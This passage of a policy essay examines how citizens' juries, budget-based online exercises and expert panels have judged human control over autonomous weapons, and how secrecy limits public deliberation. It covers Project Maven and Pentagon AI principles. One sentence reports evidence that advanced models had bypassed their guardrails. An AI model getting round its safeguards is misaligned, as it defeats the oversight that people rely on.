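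The focus groups lasted about an hour each and were meant to find out what people already thought, not to help them work out a recommendation. One author works at the British government's defence laboratory, and the paper treats public misconceptions partly as a threat to useful military research. That worry is reasonable for a laboratory, but it could lead researchers to treat an objection as a gap in knowledge even when the person objecting understands exactly how the weapon works.

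Perez Vallejos and colleagues argue that because their jurors did not reach a moral consensus, the scientific community must develop a set of norms and make them binding through regulation and law. But disagreement among 30 teenagers is a weak reason to hand the question to scientists, who also disagree about these weapons.

### Designing a weapon on a fixed budget

The jurors could ask for an off switch without giving anything up. Participatory value evaluation (PVE) is designed to require trade-offs. In this online exercise, each person chooses among options under a fixed budget and explains the choice, without group discussion. Researchers developed PVE to measure how much people value different public policies, and the Dutch government has used it on subjects including COVID-19 restrictions and flood protection.

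*Value Sensitive Design meets Participatory Value Evaluation for autonomous systems in Defence* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to military technology in Australia. The researchers first held anonymous online sessions with engineers, lawyers, ethicists and non-governmental organisations, who suggested two systems and the values that mattered in designing them. Participants expressed a general concern for the environment and for geopolitical and economic stability, which may be why one of the options for a bomb-dropping drone was an attachment for spreading seeds.

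The 1,980 Australians who completed the exercise between March and May 2023 came from a commercial online panel. The researchers recruited them to match the population on age, gender and education, and weighted the answers to correct for small mismatches. The Australian government paid for the work through a defence research centre. When asked directly at the start, 54% of participants supported autonomous systems that can select and attack targets, and 33% did not.

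Participants then improved the two systems. Specialists advised on the price of each improvement. The budget covered at most about a quarter of what was on offer, and the software rejected any design that exceeded it. Someone who wanted a person to approve attacks might therefore have to do without a spare battery or better sensors.

The submarine was for clearing mines. In its basic form, it would detonate a mine by itself if it was 99% sure that it had found one. Participants could move four sliders, which added human control, sonar sensors, batteries, or parts made in Australia and allied countries. Each slider had four positions, and the one for human control produced these results:

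| Setting for human control | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Leave the submarine fully autonomous | 31% |
| Require permission when it is less than 99% certain | 61% |
| Always require permission | 6% |
| Require permission and hourly monitoring | 1% |

The first two rows add up to 92% of participants who would let the submarine destroy a mine without asking anyone, provided it was confident enough. That figure may overstate their trust, because the results count the roughly 9% who didn't improve the submarine in any way as choosing full autonomy. These participants may have been uninterested or unable to work the sliders. Only about 22% left the submarine fully autonomous while spending money on something else.

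The researchers used a statistical method to group participants by their patterns of choices. The largest group, 69%, spread its money over all four improvements. Another 15% concentrated on batteries and bought almost no human control, and 8% put human control first. Most of those who put human control first had not supported autonomous systems when asked directly, while 65% of those who concentrated on batteries had.

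Many participants said that a mistake deep underwater was unlikely to hurt anyone, so human control mattered less there. Some thought good sensors and batteries made human input unnecessary. Others did not trust AI to make the best decisions or worried about hacking, and a few mentioned *The Terminator*. Australia's remoteness also influenced the choices. A quarter of participants paid for at least half of the submarine's parts to come from Australia and its allies, often because they feared foreign suppliers would be unreliable. By comparison, only 7% chose either of the two highest settings for human control.

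The drone was more dangerous, as it would find and bomb targets by itself. Participants read that it had struck the intended target in 98% of cases. They chose yes or no for each of seven features, within what they could afford. Video recording of the bombings was the most popular, chosen by 40%, followed by an emergency communication system (39%), extra battery power (32%), human-assisted decision making (28%), the seed spreader (18%) and a mode that let drones attack in swarms (10%). The seventh feature would have restricted where the drone could operate.

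The same statistical method divided participants into three groups on the drone:

| Share of participants | Added human-assisted decisions | Added video recording | Had supported autonomous systems when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0% | 42% | 59% |
| 23% | 44% | 34% | 49% |
| 19% | 99% | 38% | 45% |

The last column is the most surprising. In the group where nobody paid for human-assisted decisions, 41% had not said they supported autonomous systems, while 45% of the group where almost everybody paid for human-assisted decisions had said they supported autonomous systems. People's general opinion of these weapons was therefore a poor guide to how they would design one.

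People who paid for human-assisted decisions mostly wanted to prevent mistakes. One wanted to be sure the attack the drone was responding to "isn't a party boat or something". Many said dropping a bomb where people live requires a person in the loop. Those who chose video wanted to check that the drone had hit the right target, settle disputes, collect evidence of war crimes or improve the software. The researchers had included video to represent accountability, but participants rarely used that word and more often wrote about establishing the facts.

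### Why 28% doesn't mean indifference

More participants added some human control to the submarine (68%) than to the drone (28%), at least partly because the two tasks were different. The submarine task had a slider that let people add a little human control, and nearly everyone who added any chose the smallest amount. The drone task offered control as a single feature, alongside six other features instead of three, and the prices were different. The figures therefore don't show that Australians are more anxious to supervise a machine that blows up mines than one that bombs people, and the written reasons suggest the opposite.

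The two accuracy figures also measure different things. For the submarine, 99% was the confidence level the system had to reach before it acted, which is reassuring only if its confidence estimates are accurate. For the drone, 98% was its past hit rate, and participants could not ask what it had hit in the other 2% of strikes or what the weather had been. The researchers accept that the two tasks are hard to compare, and they rely mainly on the written explanations to compare them.

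The 28% figure for human-assisted decisions also has to be judged against the limited budget, which covered about a quarter of the options. If all the features had cost the same, people choosing at random would have bought each one about a quarter of the time, which is close to 28%. The result therefore shows neither a strong preference for human control nor indifference to it.

Some participants may have chosen the camera because they cared mainly about punishing those responsible for a wrongful strike. That would be a sensible choice, since footage can be used in a trial and an operator's approval may leave no trace. Participants also interpreted the features differently. One chose the emergency communication system in case of friendly fire, while others were thinking of bushfires that had cut off their phones. Those who wanted better communications for their own town had less left to spend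 on supervising the drone.

A more serious problem is that participants could not refuse to build the drone. Those who thought that such weapons should not exist could only add features to it or leave it fully autonomous. The third of participants who opposed autonomous systems chose many different combinations of features, which the researchers interpret as a more nuanced view than plain opposition. Some opponents probably did hold such a view, but others may have been choosing the least bad version of a weapon they would have banned.

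The stronger finding is that people seem to adjust human control to the danger. They often wrote that it matters less when only machines and mines are at risk, and more when people are nearby. Their choices are harder to interpret. Of the people who had left the submarine fully autonomous, 23% added human-assisted decisions to the drone, as did about 30% of everyone else (calculated by subtraction). Either many people changed their minds for good reasons when the machine changed, or some were choosing rather casually. The written reasons support the first explanation, but people can invent a reason after making a choice.

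Participants disagreed about the method. One was pleased to find an exercise about compromise, which in their experience nobody wants to discuss. Another told the researchers not to ask ordinary people such technical questions, and a third suspected the researchers were looking for evidence that the public didn't want autonomous drones.

### Experts who ranked the options twice

Participants in the Australian exercise had to make trade-offs but did not discuss them with each other. Researchers at Delft University of Technology took roughly the opposite approach during the pandemic. They invited 33 specialists in autonomous weapons or related fields to online discussions, and 14 took part, split into two groups. The participants came from the Dutch defence ministry, industry, research, policymaking and a non-governmental organisation. The results cover only the 12 who completed the steps in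 the right order.

In the scenario, an armed aircraft without a pilot was protecting soldiers who were clearing a road of bombs. It detected movement behind a rock 300 metres away. The experts considered five things that it might do, wrote down an advantage and a disadvantage of each, and ranked them, along with a sixth answer that none was acceptable. In the online session, they chose the values that each option promoted or threatened, discussed them, and ranked the options again. Before the discussion, the order from most to least acceptable was:

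1. Recognise weapons aimed at the soldiers, warn them, and do nothing more.
2. Recognise the weapons and ask permission to attack.
3. Identify the three people behind the rock by their faces as members of an opposing group, with 99% confidence, and ask the commander for permission to attack.
4. Recognise the weapons and attack automatically.
5. Identify the three people by their faces, with the same confidence, and attack automatically.
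6. None of these is acceptable.

After the discussion, the only change in the experts' ranking was that the two automatic attacks had swapped places. They now found it slightly more acceptable for the aircraft to attack by itself if it had first identified the people. Most said they hadn't changed their order or hadn't meant to, and the researchers suggest that the discussion may have influenced them without their noticing.

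One swap among twelve people is weak evidence for that conclusion, because one or two participants could have caused it and no comparison group ranked the options twice without discussing them in between. It seems more informative that, both times, the experts preferred every option in which a person made the decision to both options in which the machine did. The last place of "none of these is acceptable" doesn't show that the experts approved of automatic attacks, because anyone who accepted a simple warning had already rejected that answer.

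The discussion revealed more than the ranking. Military participants thought 99% confidence made the system more reliable. A computer vision expert thought 99% was still too uncertain and that the figure made the system harder to understand. Another participant felt very uncomfortable with the image recognition and raised concerns about privacy. Specialists disagreed about whether 99% was reassuring, so the Australians who saw similar figures on a screen had little chance of knowing how to interpret them. A panel that heard the military participants and the computer vision expert disagree would at least know to ask what the figure meant.

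The Delft researchers chose not to add sessions with lay people because they thented these would contribute no further qualitative data. They also acknowledge that people without expertise might well rank the options differently and consider other values important. Leaving out the public is defensible in a study of how specialists think, but a government would need to know whether lay people rank the options differently before claiming public support for a rule.

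### What citizens' panels on AI have said about weapons

No government or university appears to have held a representative mini-public of adults on autonomous weapons alone. The closest example is a Belgian panel on AI as a whole. The Belgian government sent 16,200 invitations, received 1,170 positive replies and drew 60 people by lot, with extra places for the young and the less well-off. They met over three weekends between February and April 2024 and wrote their own conclusions, which the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union published as *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024).

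The panel discussed topics from jobs to deepfakes, but it singled out medicine and defence as the two fields in which to discuss the "human in the loop". In war, it wrote, "ultimate responsibility must remain with humans". Yet it could accept a decision by a machine if people intervened at the input stage and controlled the data the machine used. This is a much weaker requirement than human approval of every attack. It would probably allow the drone from the opening example to continue to its truck after losing contact, because the operator chose the truck. It might also allow the drone to look for another truck, if someone had carefully checked the data it used to recognise enemy trucks.

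The panel was stricter about human involvement in general. It wanted people to take part throughout a decision so that they could explain it or intervene, especially in high-risk cases such as medical diagnosis or loans. It is odd to ask for more human involvement in a loan than in an air strike. The members may have been swayed by another argument in their report, that AI could hit targets more accurately and so reduce harm to bystanders. They also hoped that an unemotional machine might sometimes choose not to enter a conflict, though a targeting system doesn't decide whether to go to war. The report's passage on defence is three short paragraphs long. If the panel had spent a full weekend on weapons, it might have noticed the inconsistency and either resolved or defended it.

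The members wanted global agreements on AI, including basic rules for its use in armed conflict. They suggested that willing countries go first and others join later, as happened with landmines. Their position is closer to that of campaigners who want a treaty outside the CCW than to that of governments that insist on consensus, although the members were writing about AI in general.

A Swiss assembly paid even less attention to weapons. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland, chosen by weighted lottery, met for four days in November 2025. They chose their own priorities and called for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves, but none of their 20 proposals concerned weapons. The proposals dealt with work, education, copyright, cybercrime and a federal AI office. Citizens who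 set their own agenda may not discuss weapons, so anyone who wants a considered public view on the subject will probably have to ask for it.

The Swiss participants said they viewed AI more favourably at the end of the assembly than at the start. This matters for a panel on weapons because Jungherr and colleagues found that people who see more benefits in AI also tend to accept more military uses of it. An opening day on the benefits of AI in medicine might make members more tolerant of armed drones before they had heard anything about them. Organisers could check this by asking members about weapons before the first session and again after the general introduction.

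### Does the demand for human control survive?

These exercises provide little evidence that discussion changes people's minds about human control. Researchers would have to ask the same people the same question before and after discussion to show that. Only the Delft team did so, with twelve experts whose preference for human decisions did not change. The youth juries' published results don't include what the jurors thought beforehand. The Australians answered a general question about autonomous weapons, then different questions about a submarine and a drone.

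This research therefore supports neither a government that argues informed citizens stop caring about human control nor campaigners who argue that they insist on it for every strike. It does suggest that people who agree that a human must be in charge may want that control at different times. Some of the teenagers wanted someone who could stop the machine during an attack. The Belgian panel was willing to settle for human control over what went into the machine beforehand. Many Australians paid for a camera that would help people judge the attack afterwards. A rule that required only one of these would disappoint many people who had supported "human control" in a poll.

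Another limitation is that none of these studies combined discussion with trade-offs. The teenagers and the Belgians had only the discussion, and the Australians had only the trade-offs. Combining the two would not be difficult. A panel could design a drone on a budget on its first day, question a pilot, an engineer and a humanitarian lawyer over the next two, and then design it again, with the option of refusing to build it. The changes between the two designs would show how the members' priorities had shifted, and the refusals would distinguish people who wanted no weapon from those who wanted a safer one.

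The exercise would have to include jamming, because the teenager's switch in a control room works only if its signal reaches the robot. More sensors or a bigger battery would not restore the operator's connection, so members who wanted human control would have to decide what the drone should do when that connection is lost.

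## Can citizens deliberate on defence decisions that are secret and urgent?

A panel deciding what a drone should do after losing contact would ask how often the drone hits the wrong vehicle. The ministry would probably reply that the figure is secret, and might add that the country cannot wait months for a panel's opinion. Mahr argues that such secrecy and urgency keep participatory technology assessment in security mostly symbolic, meaning that people are heard but seldom change a decision.

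### Three barriers

Mahr blames closed institutions, unequal knowledge, and appeals to threat and urgency. Armed forces and intelligence agencies work behind clearances, secrecy rules and secret budgets, so outsiders often learn of a decision too late to influence it. Outsiders also don't know what data a system learned from or how well it works, so their objections are vague, and officials can mistake the vagueness for incompetence. Officials who describe military AI as a race with China can treat consultation as a delay that the country can't risk.

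In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, officials heavily stress urgency. They write that "speed wins" and set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The board could therefore waive a requirement for a citizens' panel if it existed only in Pentagon policy, but not if Congress had written it into law.

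Urgency can also lead governments to add checks. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum called for faster adoption of AI across the national security agencies and also required rigorous testing. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, attributes the change partly to evidence that advanced models had bypassed their guardrails.

Mahr's argument rests on a literature review and one case, Project Maven, the drone-video programme that Google staff protested against. Nobody held a participatory exercise on Maven, so the case can't show how one would have fared under secrecy. Mahr also writes that neither the Pentagon nor Congress began a public assessment or citizen dialogue on military AI during the project, which Mahr dates from 2017 to 2019. That seems slightly too strong, because a Pentagon advisory board held two public sessions on the ethics of military AI in the spring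 of 2019. The sessions had little visible effect, so they still fit the view that participation was symbolic.

The record may also be thin because European technology assessors chose not to study weapons. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Weber and Bresinsky's introduction to the journal issue that contains Mahr's article, reports that weapons never became a well-established subject for technology assessment in Europe. Some German universities have "civil clauses" against military research, and some colleagues had reservations about the proposal for the issue or dismissed it outright. In the United States, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published a study of the effects of nuclear war in 1979 and one on directed-energy missile defence in 1984. Experts rather than citizens wrote those studies, but they still gave the public useful analysis of some of the most secret weapons of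 the Cold War. If European assessors avoided weapons by choice, secrecy explains less of the thin record than Mahr suggests.

### What citizens could judge without secrets

One reply to Mahr is that citizens can debate general rules without classified facts, even though they can't debate operations. Parliaments already legislate on surveillance this way. The law sets out when a judge may approve a warrant, and members can vote on it without knowing whose phone the police are tapping. For weapons, this reply holds for only some questions.

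| Question | Could citizens answer it from public evidence? |
|---|---|
| Should a person's approval lapse when the drone loses contact? | Yes. Engineers can explain the options without describing a particular drone. |
| May a weapon select people as targets, or only equipment? | Yes. The question is mainly moral and legal. |
| How long should an officer have to check a proposed target? | Mostly. Research on automation bias is public, but the pace of real operations may not be. |
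| How many wrong strikes in a hundred are too many? | Partly. Citizens can set a ceiling, but they would want to know how human pilots perform. |
| How often does this drone hit the wrong vehicle? | No. The answer depends on secret test results and strike records. |
| Would publishing a time limit help an enemy? | No. The answer depends on intelligence about what the enemy can do. |
| Should the drone attack this truck tonight? | No. The intelligence is secret and there is no time. |

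The ministry may not know the drone's real error rate either. Suppose the drone hit the wrong vehicle in two of 100 test runs. The standard 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 0.2% to 7%, and the tests may have taken place in clear weather with no decoys. After a real strike, there may be no one who can check the site. Publishing the 2% figure would therefore give a panel less information than it seems to.

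Citizens can decide what error rate is acceptable without seeing classified test results. They could recommend that a drone may continue without contact only if it hits the wrong target in fewer than one in 100 strikes under jamming, and leave an inspector with clearance to find out which models pass. This would make testing more demanding, because the inspector would need about 300 realistic test runs without an error to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. A ministry might reasonably object to the cost, but it would have to do so openly.

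The distinction between general rules and secret operations is hard to maintain when a rule is vague. Citizens who endorsed "appropriate levels of human judgment" would be endorsing whatever officials later decided it meant, mostly in secret. The public could more easily judge a rule that specifies a time limit, a type of target and a maximum error rate.

A drawback of specific rules is that an enemy can read them. If a government announced that its drones abandon an attack after thirty seconds without contact, the enemy would try to jam them for longer than that. To prevent this, a panel could choose an acceptable range, say between ten seconds and a minute, and the ministry could keep the exact figure secret. The public would then have to trust an inspector's word that the figure lies within the range.

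Urgency is a weaker objection than secrecy to deliberating on general rules, because these rules change slowly. The first American directive on autonomous weapons stood for more than ten years. An average citizens' assembly would take too long for the 90-day revision ordered in 2026, but it would fit within the yearly reviews due to follow. A panel could not keep up with drone design in Ukraine, where engineers sometimes change the software within weeks, so its rules would have to cover what a drone does, whatever software it runs.

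### When governments have asked the public

Governments and researchers have consulted the public on defence and intelligence several times. Of these consultations, a British study in 2025 came closest to a deliberation about secret work. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of the Alan Turing Institute, examined when people accept intelligence agencies and police processing personal data, and whether it matters if a machine does the processing. Savanta's *Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security* (2025) reports the study's poll of 3,035 adults and an extra 519 people aged 18 to 24. Another 33 members of the public sat on a citizens' panel.

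Northumbria University's *Study identifies attitudes towards personal data processing for national security* reports that almost 80% of people in the poll supported the agencies' use of personal data to investigate terrorism and serious crime. Only 42% supported building tools that predict people's future behaviour, and 28% opposed it. Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* (2025) reports that 61% said they understood the agencies' work only "slightly" or "not at all".

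The panel supported machine learning provided there were assurances about accuracy, fairness, safeguards and human oversight. These conditions are sensible, and the members didn't need secret files to reach them. Powell, Oswald and Janjeva (2025), in *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing*, conclude that telling people more about existing oversight would probably increase trust. Many participants had assumed there was hardly any oversight and were reassured to learn otherwise.

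Reassurance is a good sign only if the oversight works. In 2023 a British tribunal found that MI5, the domestic security service, had unlawfully held large amounts of personal data, and that home secretaries had kept signing warrants despite clear signs of the problem. A panel that learns about the safeguards should also learn about failures like this. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Brian Leveson, welcomed the study and hoped it would inform decisions, but he had no duty to answer the panel, and no rule appears to have changed because of the study.

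In a much larger exercise in 2014, about 2,000 people from nine European countries discussed surveillance technology at "citizen summits", according to *Public Feeling on Privacy Security Surveillance* (2015). Organisers seem able to find willing participants.

The Pentagon's 2019 consultation on ethical principles for AI dealt with weapons more directly. The Defense Innovation Board planned three public sessions, each alongside a closed meeting of experts. It had to cancel the one at Harvard because a government shutdown had closed the office that publishes the legally required notice. The other two took place at Carnegie Mellon University in March and Stanford in April. VentureBeat's *The U.S. military wants your opinion on AI ethics* (2019) reports that about two dozen speakers at Stanford, including campaigners against killer robots, professors, military contractors and veterans, had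 up to five minutes each. Those who sent written comments included the International Committee of the Red Cross and employees of Raytheon, Booz Allen Hamilton and Snap.

Insiders had more time than the public to influence the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*. According to its appendix, an internal working group met 13 times, and more than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians "cross-examined" the draft. The board says the officers' comments helped it avoid compromising "mission effectiveness", but it does not credit the public with any such change.

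The department changed the wording again when it adopted the principles in February 2020, and overall it loosened the text after the public had commented on it. The board had proposed that people remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as their development and use. The final text, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, leaves out "outcomes". The department also promised to "minimize" unintended bias, where the board had wanted steps to "avoid" it. The board had asked for "human or automated" means of switching off a system that misbehaves. The department kept the off switch but dropped those words, so the principle doesn't specify that a person must be able to use it. The department did strengthen the text in one way, by changing "should" to "will".

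The principles have not lasted well. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that the January 2026 strategy doesn't mention the ethical use of AI and requires contracts to permit "any lawful use". The strategy doesn't explicitly rescind the older policy on human control, so commanders may be unsure how much weight to give that policy. Later that month the defence secretary approved merging the Defense Innovation Board into a new body. The Department of War's announcement, *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026), describes the older boards as an era of "indecisive overlapping groups".

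Germany used a proper lottery but asked a very broad question. In 2020 the Bundestag's Council of Elders, which manages the parliament's business, agreed to try a citizens' assembly on "Germany's role in the world". According to the Bundestag, roughly 160 people chosen by lot met online for 50 hours over ten sessions in January and February 2021. DW's *What should be Germany's role in the world?* reports that more than 40 specialists briefed them. The organisers split the members at random into five groups, only one of which dealt with peace and security.

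The assembly made 32 proposals, of which the German Development Institute (2021) highlights climate protection, sustainable food, more development aid and a ministry for sustainability. Members presented the results to the foreign minister in April, and in May the Bundestag referred them to its committee on European affairs, according to the Bürgerrat's *Implementation phase*. Defence decisions are hard to trace to the assembly. German defence policy changed abruptly in February 2022. Three days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a €100 billion fund for the armed forces, without a citizens' assembly on it first.

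The German exercise probably had more influence on procedure. Bürgerrat's *Citizens' assemblies are ready for the national league* reports that the Bundestag's administration judged citizens' assemblies capable of handling questions of national policy. In 2023 the Bundestag convened its own assembly, on food.

Ireland, the country best known for citizens' assemblies, chose to hold a Consultative Forum on International Security Policy rather than an assembly on security. Micheál Martin, the minister for foreign affairs and defence, convened the forum, which met for four days in Cork, Galway and Dublin in June 2023. Panels of specialists discussed neutrality, cyberattacks, peacekeeping and the "triple lock", under which Ireland needs the approval of its government, its parliament and the UN to send more than 12 soldiers on a mission abroad. Members of the public could register to attend, ask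 questions and send in written views. Protesters interrupted some sessions, and President Michael D. Higgins criticised the choice of speakers.

Louise Richardson, who chaired the forum, reported in October that there was no popular mandate for abandoning neutrality, but that the experts tended to favour reconsidering the triple lock. A month later Martin announced legislation to remove the UN's role in it. He had already complained that the rule gave Russia a veto over Irish missions, so the forum may have given him support for a change he wanted anyway. Choosing participants by lottery would have been a more convincing test of whether that support existed.

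Participants in Germany and Ireland could discuss their subjects using public information, yet their influence on defence policy is about as hard to find as that of the speakers at Stanford, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. None of these exercises asked people to choose between specific rules that a ministry was about to adopt. Such a choice would have made influence more likely and easier to detect.

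### Showing the secrets to a few outsiders

Some questions depend on secret facts, and Mahr discusses several ways of giving outsiders more access to them. An advisory board whose members have security clearance could review secret projects. Britain has had a similar body for surveillance since 2018, the Technology Advisory Panel. It advises the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the use of surveillance powers by the intelligence agencies and police. In 2024 panel members joined inspections at the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024*.

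The panel gets access that no citizens' assembly could expect. It can legally require organisations to hand over documents, though it has never used this power. Its members helped inspectors examine MI5's computer systems after serious failures were discovered there. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* also describes the drawbacks of this access. Three of the panel's six members have backgrounds in the defence industry or intelligence. People can join only by invitation and must pass the most intrusive level of vetting. The chair, Muffy Calder, says that the members are experts who "aren't representing anything".

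Vetting can also keep out critics. IPCO wanted to hire Eric Kind, an expert on surveillance law, as its head of investigations. MI5 objected to his work with privacy groups, and the Home Office refused him clearance. A court later found the refusal unfair, but he did not get the job. Vetting for a board on autonomous weapons would keep out critics in the same way if it excluded everyone who had worked with Stop Killer Robots.

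Clearance doesn't guarantee that insiders will be honest, either. In June 2025 the BBC reported that MI5 had persuaded IPCO to change a critical report by giving it false information about MI5's handling of a violent agent. IPCO said the assurances were "incorrect". Even when oversight works, outsiders have trouble telling. In 2024 the judicial commissioners, the current and former judges who approve surveillance warrants, refused 13 of the more than 7,000 applications they considered. They asked for clarification in 93 cases, and agencies revised some applications to win approval. The published figures are consistent with either careful applications or lenient commissioners.

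Vetting everyone on a citizens' panel for security clearance takes months, and some people would refuse it or fail because of their finances, foreign relatives or political activity. The remaining members would no longer be a fair sample, and they couldn't explain their reasons to anyone else.

Closed parliamentary hearings avoid part of this problem, because voters chose the people in the room. Legislators can also act on what they hear by changing a law or a budget, but they can't tell the public why. In 2011 Ron Wyden, a member of the US Senate's intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law. He could not say what the interpretation was. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the mass collection of phone records. Closed hearings would let a few experts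 or campaigners advise a defence committee on a real weapon, but they would be a poor substitute for public debate about the rule governing that weapon.

Members of simulated forums instead discuss an invented case, such as a fictional drone over a fictional town, so organisers need no secrets, can let anyone take part and can publish everything. But a ministry can dismiss the recommendations by claiming that the real facts are different, and nobody outside can check. The British youth juries also showed how far an invented report can steer a discussion. An official with clearance could reduce both problems by reading the scenario beforehand and certifying that it doesn't mislead, though this would give the official some power over the material.

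Audits by vetted outsiders are the most promising way to check an error rate. Mahr cites a proposal by Lindelauf and Meerveld to keep military algorithms closed to the general market but open to inspection by trusted partners. An auditor could run a drone through hundreds of tests and publish only whether it met the standard. The public would learn something that debate could not establish, but would have to trust the auditor, who would depend on the ministry for the drone and probably for much of the data. After the MI5 affair, it seems wise to give the auditor a legal right to collect data directly and to let parliament choose the auditor.

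Audits and simulated forums complement each other. Citizens can decide in public what standard a weapon must meet, and people with clearance can check whether it does. Mahr also suggests an independent ombudsman, who could publish the auditor's results, and regular public reports on defence AI, which could include them.

### A forum on human approval

Suppose the British Ministry of Defence wants a rule on what armed drones may do after losing contact, and parliament tells it to consult a citizens' forum first. The organisers send out 20,000 invitations. When Belgium recruited its panel on AI, about 7% of those invited accepted, and the same rate would give about 1,400 volunteers. The organisers draw 110 of them, expecting one in ten to drop out, which leaves about 100. This kind of recruitment is well tested, though a defence topic might attract fewer people or a different mix of people.

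To correct for that, the organisers also ask the volunteers what they think of armed drones, and poll 1,000 people on the same question. If 40% of those polled but 55% of the volunteers oppose the drones, the organisers reserve 44 of the 110 places for opponents. In 2020, Britain's national climate assembly similarly matched its members to the population's level of concern about climate change. This matching makes the forum harder to dismiss as a gathering of pacifists or enthusiasts, but it can't correct for differences the organisers didn't ask about.

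A hundred people are too few to measure national opinion. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share who choose an answer. When opinion is evenly split, the margin is 9.8 percentage points for 100 people and 3.1 for 1,000. If 58 of the forum's 100 members voted to let approval lapse, the 95% range would be about 48% to 68%, so we couldn't conclude that most of the public would agree even after the same discussion. In a poll of 1,000, the range around 58% would be about 55% to 61%, which is clearly a majority.

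The forum's true margin of error is even wider, because members influence each other when they talk. If they sat at fixed tables of eight and the correlation between views at the same table were 0.1, the 100 votes would give about as much information as 59 independent ones, and the margin would rise to nearly 13 points. Moving people between tables should reduce this effect. The 0.1 is only an illustration, as nobody has measured this correlation for a forum on weapons.

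The forum is better at showing whether people change their minds. Suppose 22 members move towards letting approval lapse and eight move away from it, a net shift of 14 points. To find out whether the discussion caused this, the organisers give the same questionnaires to 500 volunteers who missed out on a place. If a similar share of the volunteers changed their minds, but in equal numbers each way, the margin on the difference would be around 11 points, so the shift would probably not be due to chance. The comparison group costs little, and the earlier exercises on autonomous weapons had no such group.

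The members vote on a precise question. *A person has approved a drone attack on one vehicle, and the drone has then lost contact with that person. What should the rule be?* They rank four answers:

1. The drone must abandon the attack.
2. It may complete the attack within a time limit, and only outside towns.
3. It may complete the attack for as long as it can track the vehicle.
4. The armed forces should not have drones that can attack after losing contact.

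They rank these four answers three times, assuming in turn that one, two and five of every 100 completed strikes hit the wrong vehicle. A member whose ranking never changes probably objects to the machine acting alone, while one whose ranking changes when the mistakes rise from two to five is weighing outcomes. Varying the error rate changed many people's answers in survey experiments, which supports doing it here. The three error rates and four answers are matters of judgement, so campaigners and officers should both have a chance to amend them.

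The forum meets for eight days over four weekends. The ministry names three expert witnesses, humanitarian and campaign groups name three, and the members choose two more after the first weekend, probably including a drone pilot who has flown under jamming. Half of the members, chosen at random, hear the ministry's witnesses first, and the other half hear the groups' witnesses first. With 50 people in each half, comparing the halves would reveal an effect of witness order only if it were about 20 points or more, but an effect that large would be a good reason to distrust the result. Experiments on poll wording suggest that balance matters, but they don't show how many witnesses a forum needs.

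The OECD puts the cost of citizens' assemblies at about £990 per member per day, and of the smaller citizens' juries at about £365. At those rates, 100 people meeting for eight days would cost between roughly £290,000 and £790,000. There would be further costs for the comparison group, the poll, and having someone with clearance check that the briefing material is not misleading.

The ministry publishes a draft rule before the forum starts so that anyone can later compare it with the final version. After the forum makes its recommendations, the ministry has 60 days to accept, amend or reject each one in writing. This deadline is realistic, since British governments already aim to answer parliamentary committees within about two months. The cases from outside defence don't settle whether a deadline increases the forum's influence. If the ministry says that its reason for rejecting a recommendation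 is secret, it must give the reason to a parliamentary committee with access to classified material, which then announces whether it found the reason adequate. No country seems to have tried this with a citizens' forum.

Once the materials are ready, the process takes about 29 weeks: eight for invitations, ten for the meetings, two for the report and nearly nine for the reply. A first attempt would probably take longer than that, since ECAST's projects in the United States took at least 18 months including preparation. If a war began in the meantime, the ministry could bring in its draft rule immediately, but the rule would expire after a year unless the ministry had answered the forum. The one-year limit is a guess at how long an emergency can justify acting without public deliberation, and parliament might choose a shorter one.

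## Can staff protests and company refusals stand in for public deliberation?

No government has tried a forum like that. In the United States, some of the strongest outside pressure over military AI has come from engineers and companies, who can refuse to build the software or to sell it without conditions. Google's employees pushed the company out of a Pentagon project in 2018. In 2026, Anthropic insisted on two limits on military use of its models, and the government tried to cut it off from federal business.

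### Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven, its drone-video programme, in April 2017. By the end of the year Google was the project's most important corporate partner, but neither side had announced this, and reporters found out only in early 2018. That April more than 3,100 employees signed a letter telling management that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked Google to cancel the work and promise never to build warfare technology. Mahr adds that they objected to the military using their work without open debate or their consent.

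Managers held staff meetings and soon gave way on the contract. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that the company would not renew it when it expired in 2019. The principles Google published on 7 June 2018 promised less than the employees had asked for, ruling out AI for weapons but allowing other military work, such as cybersecurity and logistics.

Palantir, a data company with long ties to the security services, took over key parts of Maven in 2019, and in Mahr's account the programme continued without slowing. In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir $480 million for an advanced version, the Maven Smart System, and a year later it raised the contract's ceiling to about $1.3 billion. NATO also bought a version. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a secure place in the budget.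 By then Maven was combining intelligence from many sources and helping officers choose targets.

Google dropped the pledge on weapons from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help support national security. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million that July. Employees also had less power by then. In 2024, Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

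### Anthropic's two limits

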